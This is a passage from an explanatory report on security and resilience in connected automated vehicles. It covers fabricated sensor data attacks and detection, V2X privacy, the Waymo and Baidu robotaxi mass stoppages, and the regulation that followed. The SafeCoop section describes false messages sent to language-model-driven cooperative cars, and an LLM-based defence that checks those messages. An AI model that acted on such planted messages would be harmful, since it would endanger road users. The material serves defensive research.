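False sensor data can add a nonexistent vehicle or remove a real one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested each attack in 300 simulated scenarios. Three to five connected cars shared data, and one of them sent false data about a spot within 30 metres of the car it was trying to mislead. The table shows how often each attack worked.

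| What the cars share | A false vehicle appears | A real vehicle disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86% | 87% |
| Neural-network features | 90% | 99% |
| Object lists | 99% | 0.3% |

With object lists, one honest report is enough to keep a real vehicle on the list, so a single sender of false reports can add vehicles but almost never remove them. For the merging car, missing a real vehicle is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there. Sharing features found more objects in the V2X-Real tests, but the difficulty of removing real vehicles is a good reason to prefer object lists.

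The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at the Mcity test track and replayed them through Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario, a fake vehicle made the software stop during a right turn. In another, a car pulled out of a parking space onto the main road while false data hid a vehicle coming from behind, and the replay ended in a collision.

Smaller falsehoods can do harm by misleading the car's own predictor. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack in which false data shifted a real vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre in each frame. Over several frames, the receiving car's tracking error grew to about 1.4 metres, which led its predictor to make an average forecast error of 3 to 5 metres. The predicted path came within 3 metres of the receiving car, close enough to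 trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of simulated scenarios and 7% to 11% of those recorded from real cars.

The cars in a recording can't react, as in other open-loop tests. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) finds the same limit in the usual datasets of false messages. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore also ran a small set of simulations in which the cars did react. False data caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 scenarios and raised the risk of a collision in 4 of another 10.

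In a line of vehicles, the follower's radar limits the damage. The simple cooperative controller described earlier adds k_a times the reported acceleration of the car ahead to a response based on radar. If that car is holding its speed but its messages give an acceleration *a*, the follower settles closer than intended by

k_a × a / k_p

If k_a and k_p are both 0.5, a false acceleration of 2 metres per second squared leaves the follower 2 metres too close, which is tolerable in a gap of 20 metres.

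Messages that hide braking are more dangerous. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared while its messages report an acceleration of 2. The radio part of the controller then requests 1 metre per second squared of acceleration instead of 3 of braking. If k_v is 1, the speed term makes up this difference only once the follower is 4 metres per second faster than the car ahead. The shrinking distance adds some braking before then, but the follower has lost the early warning that justified the short gap.

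*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) tests a controller designed to withstand false data on three vehicles linked by Wi-Fi. In one experiment, the controller prevented collisions when false data arrived. In another, the vehicles detected the source of the false data and rearranged the line to isolate it.

Cars that cooperate through language are vulnerable too. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran 32 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with four connected cars using the LangCoop system.

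| Messages | Driving score | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 55.9 | 72% |
| None | 34.7 | 56% |
| False content | 30.3 | 43% |
| False content, with a defence | 51.3 | 63% |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.3 | 58% |
| Delayed or repeated, with a defence | 46.3 | 57% |

Cars that received false messages did worse overall than cars that received none, mainly because they completed less of their routes. They hit other vehicles about half as often, but they also drove shorter distances.

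The defence uses language models to check each message for harmful content and compare it with the car's own view, other cars' messages and the sender's earlier messages. Its F1 score, which is high only if it finds most false senders and makes few false accusations, was 62% for false content, 67% when the false sender also posed as several cars, and 33% for delayed or repeated messages. The checks took about a second, but the simulator paused while they ran, so the driving scores are optimistic.

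### How well the checks work

The simplest checks look for messages that can't be true. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) lists several for objects that cars report to each other. A car shouldn't report an object that it couldn't have seen from its stated position, and two cars with a view of the same spot shouldn't disagree about whether it is empty. Disagreeing with several cars counts more heavily against a car than disagreeing with one.

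A receiver can also use a sender's radio signal to estimate how far away the sender is, then compare that distance with the reported position. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes such a check, which drops a suspicious message without penalising the sender. The researchers had tried penalties, but measurement noise lowered trust in honest cars.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each car share a map of the areas its lidar showed to be free or occupied, then compared the detected objects with the combined maps. They report catching 91.5% of false data with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Their detailed results are a little weaker, with 81% to 84% caught for each type of false data they designed and false-alarm rates of 2% to 6%. For pedestrians, the false-alarm rate rose to about 14%, because small map errors matter more for small objects.

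They also measured how much the other cars' maps helped. These figures include honest detection errors, which makes them lower:

| Check | Non-existent vehicles caught | Missing vehicles caught |
|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 70–78% | 24–29% |
| Own sensors and other cars' maps | 80–85% | 38–43% |

The maps help only if at least one honest car can see the place in question. In the simulated scenarios, honest cars covered almost 96% of the area within 30 metres, but every scene had several connected cars. With few connected cars on the road, a false report of a pedestrian behind a parked van might go undetected.

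Voting among senders can also fail because the certificate system lets each device hold at least 20 valid certificates at once, so a compromised device could pose as 20 cars and outvote the honest ones. Brecht and colleagues accepted this risk because using a separate certificate for every five minutes would have required each device to store more than 300,000 certificates to cover three years.

Small falsehoods are the hardest to catch. Earlier checks caught at most 13% of the half-metre shifts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while random guessing would have caught 5%. Zhang, Zhang and Mao built a check that focuses on the objects that matter to the car's next move and applies more scrutiny whenever the shared result differs from what the car's own sensors show. It caught 58% to 84% in simulated data and about half in real recordings.

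Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if false messages are rare. Suppose one shared detection in 1,000 is false, and a check catches 84% of the false detections but also flags 2% of the true ones. It would raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 detections, and only about one would be correct. A car can still ignore a message that triggers an alarm, but a single alarm is poor grounds for revoking the sender's credentials.

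*Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (2025) describes the same trade-off for vehicles driving in a line. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more false messages but also flags more honest vehicles. A better detection method can reduce both errors to some extent. *CATS* (2025) simulated traffic in Berlin and Boston, with faulty sensors in 2.5% of vehicles and another 2.5% sending false data on purpose. Its filter let through 257 times fewer bad messages than a reputation system tuned to catch bad messages, but it wrongly dropped three times as many good messages as a version tuned to keep them.

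### Why checking a message takes a prediction

The receiving car can check the first moments of any shared plan against its own sensors, but it has to compare the rest with its own forecast. A forecast based only on what a car can physically do would let almost any false plan pass, because five seconds ahead it covers the 75-metre stretch calculated earlier.

A learned predictor checks messages more strictly, but it will also flag some true plans as suspicious because they are unusual. These are the most useful plans to send, because the receiver could have predicted the others.

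Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance that the main-road car will brake hard in the next few seconds, and a message then announces exactly that. Suppose also that one message in 1,000 is false, and that half of the false ones announce hard braking. Then 2% of the honest messages and 50% of the false ones would look like this, so the chance that the message is honest is

(0.999 × 0.02) / (0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 98%

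If the predictor had estimated a 0.01% chance of braking, the same message would be true only about 17% of the time. The receiver therefore needs the predictor's probability to judge how likely the message is to be true.

The car can also consider the consequences of being wrong about a message. If a message gives it reason to be more cautious, the car can start slowing gently at once while its sensors look for confirmation. If a message would lead it to drive less cautiously, for example by indicating that a gap will open, the car should wait for its sensors to confirm this first, as in the negotiated merge. It should never ignore a vehicle that its own sensors have detected because of a message. These rules protect the merging car from the worst errors, but it will sometimes still have to wait despite a shared plan, and a false warning would still slow it down.

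### What the broadcasts reveal

Anyone with a receiver can read a car's status messages. Pseudonym certificates make it harder to tell that messages received in two distant places came from the same car. A car that is driven for an hour a day and switches certificates every five minutes makes 84 switches a week among 20 certificates, so it uses each one about four times. Someone with receivers around a city could therefore link a few sightings of the car, but only within that week.

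Pseudonyms do little against someone who can receive every message. A car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres between messages, so an eavesdropper can link the last position sent under one certificate to the first sent under the next. A journey from a private house to a workplace may then identify the driver even without a name. Sharing the car's planned path for the next five seconds adds little to this risk, because the next 50 status messages would reveal the same movement, but sharing its full planned route would add more.

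The system also limits what its own staff can learn. One organisation knows which device requested certificates but can't read them, and another creates the certificates without knowing who will receive them. At least two organisations would have to collude to track a car. Another organisation can tell the misbehaviour authority whether two suspicious messages came from the same device without identifying the device. If the authority then revokes the device, the published entry lets anyone recognise its later messages but not its earlier ones.

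The certificate system addresses part of the privacy objection that many individuals raised to the 2017 American proposal, but Brecht and colleagues write that countering a large network of receivers would require further technical measures and possibly new laws.

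## What happens when the network or the fleet fails?

A car that breaks down blocks one lane for a while, but many cars can stop at once if something they all depend on fails, such as a mobile network, a company's servers, a software version or the certificates that let cars accept one another's messages. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each is out of action for one hour in 720, or about an hour a month. If the faults are independent, the average number of cars stopped at any time is

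1,000 × 1/720 ≈ 1.4

and the chance that ten or more are stopped at once is about two in a million. If one shared fault causes all the downtime, all 1,000 cars stop for the same hour. Each car is equally reliable in both cases, so a figure for average reliability can't show how likely a mass stoppage is. Even a small shared part matters:

| Share of downtime from a shared fault | Cars stopped at an ordinary moment | How often all 1,000 stop for an hour |
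|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Practically never |
| 1% | 1.4 | Every 8 years |
| 10% | 1.3 | Every 10 months |
| All | 0 | Every month |

On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the first two rows apart.

Robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Wuhan have had mass stoppages. The networks involved linked each car to its operator, not to other cars, so these stoppages show the risk of depending on a network but don't test V2V.

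### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure how to proceed can request advice from a person at the company, which the industry calls remote assistance. That person doesn't drive the car but tells it the safest action, and the car then usually carries on.

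Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars requested confirmation first, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

Waymo doesn't give its staffing, but invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help after every hour of driving, each answer takes 30 seconds, and 12 people are on duty. They can answer 1,440 requests an hour and receive fewer than 1,000, so only about eight cars are waiting at any time.

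If dark traffic signals make each car request help after every 15 minutes of driving, the staff still give 1,440 answers an hour. Each answer keeps one car moving for 15 minutes, so only 360 cars are driving at any time. The other 640 wait about 27 minutes each. Cars need help four times as often per hour of driving, but 80 times as many are stopped. Avoiding the backlog would take more than 30 staff.

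The other remedy is for cars to request confirmation less often. In the example, a request every 30 minutes would cut the number waiting from 640 to 280. Waymo chose this approach. It had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. A car that requests confirmation less often has to rely more on its own prediction of who will go first.

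Waymo paused its service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Tow-truck operators told Axios that they had moved Waymo cars for hours. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, had called the company's chief executive after hearing that some of the cars were blocking emergency vehicles. Public transport also had to cut services during the blackout.

Months later, at a hearing on 2 March 2026, the head of the city's emergency management department objected that police and other responders were having to move the cars themselves (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

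### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, Baidu's ride service, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm (Caixin Global, 2026). They attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and reported no injuries. A traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, while other counts are as low as about 80. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the fault may not have reached all of them.

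Some passengers stayed inside their stopped robotaxis for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but people were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger stuck on an elevated part of a ring road told Wang (2026) that customer service didn't answer repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Wang also mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

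The emergency button worked for some passengers and not for others. One passenger quoted in 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reached a person within seconds, heard that the network had failed, and got out. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another pressed the button several times, and the system hung up each time. That passenger made more than 20 phone calls before anyone answered. If one fault stops a hundred cars, the passengers in all of them need the same call centre.

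Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken connection between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they lost their link to the cloud. This fits what passengers heard, but it isn't an official finding.

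Baidu suspended its Wuhan service, and three central government agencies called for safety reviews in every city with robotaxis or pilots. China also stopped issuing new permits for cars that drive without human help, as Bloomberg reported in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). This kept rival companies from adding cars under new permits, even though their cars had kept running. Fleets still grew, presumably under permits companies already held. Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that WeRide had gone from about 800 cars in China to about 1,000 in a month.

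The review ended in late June and permitting slowly resumed, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By early August, people could again order an Apollo Go car in parts of Wuhan, mostly in the suburbs.

### Why stopped cars blocked one another

When an automated vehicle can't continue, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is less likely. Stopping immediately may be reasonable for a single car that has lost its connection, because other traffic can drive around it. But a hundred cars doing the same can close a ring road, and the staff sent to rescue them have to travel on the blocked roads.

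In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which he argues is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Suppose ten robotaxis are stuck in a line in one lane, and all ten have asked for help. Only the front car can move. If staff answer in random order, they will on average reach it with their fifth or sixth answer, and the earlier answers will achieve nothing. A system that tracked the cars' positions would answer the front car first, and could also send approaching cars down another street.

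Smith's argument therefore supports more coordination between vehicles, even though the trouble began with a connection. Waymo could provide much of this through its own servers, since it runs all the cars. But the servers can't help a car they can't reach, and some experts suspected at first that the blackout had cut the mobile network too. Direct V2X radios run on the car's own power and need no cell tower. With them, a stopped car could have signalled to the robotaxi behind it that it was waiting for help, and the second car could have changed lane before getting stuck. Nobody has tested this in a real blackout.

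*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes another jam in San Francisco, on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the cars blocked traffic for hours. The shared cause was the traffic jam itself, which kept many cars from their chargers at the same time, and network problems played little part. A fleet operator that knew how fast the streets were filling could have sent cars home earlier, or kept those with low batteries out of the area.

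V2V would also add new parts that can fail for many cars at once. LTE C-V2X radios get their timing from satellites, so interference with satellite signals could disrupt every such radio in a district. A faulty list of revoked certificates could make cars ignore valid messages from nearby cars. In a blackout, a traffic light without a backup battery goes dark and stops sending its timing at the same moment.

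Dresner and Stone's junction reservations have a similar weakness. If the junction's computer fails, no car receives a confirmation, so every approaching car stops at the entrance. This is safe, but no car can cross until the cars switch to another rule, such as a four-way stop.

### Designing for a lost connection

The most important protection is that each car can drive safely without any messages. A robotaxi on an elevated road with no hard shoulder might be 2 kilometres from the next exit when the network fails. At 40 km/h, it would have to drive for three minutes using only its own sensors, map and predictions. A car that can't do this depends on the network for safety, even if it drives well when connected.

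Even cars that had merged for years by exchanging requests and replies would need a prediction system ready to take over the moment the network failed.

Cars that lose their connection can still drive safely and cause a traffic jam. If they go back from 0.6-second gaps to 1.4-second gaps, a highway lane's capacity falls to about 2,200 vehicles an hour. If 4,000 an hour keep arriving, the queue grows by 1,800 vehicles every hour. A road authority that relied on the extra capacity would need a plan for reducing the inflow.

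If the car can't continue, it should stop somewhere harmless. Zhu told Wang that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Smith has argued for four years that J3016, the SAE standard that defines the levels of automation, should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. He suggests that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4, where a car needs no human to take over. The level matters because, for example, the permits China froze applied to level 4 vehicles.

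A backup connection adds less protection if it relies on the same electricity supply as the main one, even if it has its own cables. Suppose a car can use two mobile networks, each of which is down for one hour in 720. If their faults are independent, both are down together for an hour about once every 59 years. If 1% of each network's downtime comes from power cuts that affect both, those cuts alone take both down for an hour about once every eight years. Smith says he hadn't asked Waymo whether it has several networks or an alternative to mobile service.

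Variety in software has a similar effect. If half the fleet runs one company's driving software and half runs another's, a fault in either stops 500 cars instead of 1,000. Average downtime stays about the same because either program can fail, but the worst day is half as bad. However, engineers have to test two systems, and in a connected fleet the systems also have to interpret each other's messages correctly.

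A software update can give every car in a fleet the same fault overnight, even if the update was meant to fix an earlier one. Operators can limit this risk by sending each new version to a few cars first. Suppose an update for a fleet of 1,000 cars has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 hours of driving, and ten cars test it for 15 hours a day. The chance that the fault appears within a week is 65%. If another 100 cars then run the update for a week, the fault is almost certain to appear while the other 890 cars still have the old version.

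A staged release doesn't reveal a fault that appears only when traffic lights lose power. It doesn't reveal a queue for remote help either, because ten cars that each ask for help four times an hour produce 40 requests an hour, which one person can answer. Waymo's checks had worked in smaller outages, and the problem appeared only when an outage covered a third of the city.

Operators have to test mass failure directly. They could cut the connection to a hundred cars at once on a closed site, send remote staff many times the usual number of requests, or simulate a city in which every fifth street is blocked. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he says regulators should demand proof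 that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout because it could damage roads, power and mobile networks together while people are trying to leave.

Smith and Matt Wansley, a fellow law professor, want emergency planning to cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and mass dependence on automated vehicles. If many households had given up their own cars, a stopped fleet would leave people unable to evacuate, even if every vehicle had parked properly.

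### What regulators require

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026, and the parts on emergencies took effect on 1 July. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, local emergency officials can electronically declare a temporary no-entry zone, and a company must direct its cars out within two minutes of receiving the order. Companies must also provide access to a manual override and update their plans for dealing with first responders every year. Those plans must explain how to remove a car from the road, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

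These rules deal with several of the complaints from December, but the no-entry order works only if it reaches the cars. In a failure like Wuhan's, if the cars there did lose their connection, the company would receive the order but couldn't pass it on. The 30-second rule also has a gap, because a company could answer the call in time and still be unable to move the car.

The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it, CDLLife reports. The power over fleet size partly meets a request from Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator. They wanted companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large failures. Cummings also wants federal rules that require backup remote operations. As of May 2026, the United States had a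 draft bill but no federal safety law for automated vehicles, according to Gioino.

China has gone further at the national level with its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Outside testers must check compliance on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

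The draft submitted for approval in June contained the clause most relevant to the Wuhan failure. According to 数智研究社, the clause requires a car to handle the situation with its own onboard system if its connection is unstable or its remote assistance fails. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. A separate Chinese standard on software updates, which has applied to new vehicle types since July 2026, requires makers to have a system for managing updates, including those sent over the air.

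*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, summarises Shanghai's local measures, which took effect on 30 October. A driverless test or demonstration vehicle must respond to a failure with a minimal risk manoeuvre, and if it can't move, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each car needs its own remote safety officer unless special approval allows one officer for every three cars.

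For the 1,000 cars in the earlier example, that means at least 334 officers instead of 12, which would be plenty for the surge of requests in a blackout. The extra officers wouldn't help cars that can't reach one. The 15-minute rule is easy to meet for one stuck car, but a stoppage on Wuhan's scale would require staff to reach about 100 cars within the same 15 minutes, through the traffic jam those cars had caused.

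DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), the French transport ministry's guidance on remote intervention, treats remote intervention as one of the functions that keep an automated transport service safe. An operator that relies on it for safety has to include it in the safety demonstration. The same principle would suit V2V. A carmaker whose cars rely on messages from nearby cars to merge safely would have to show what its cars do when no car on the road is receiving messages.
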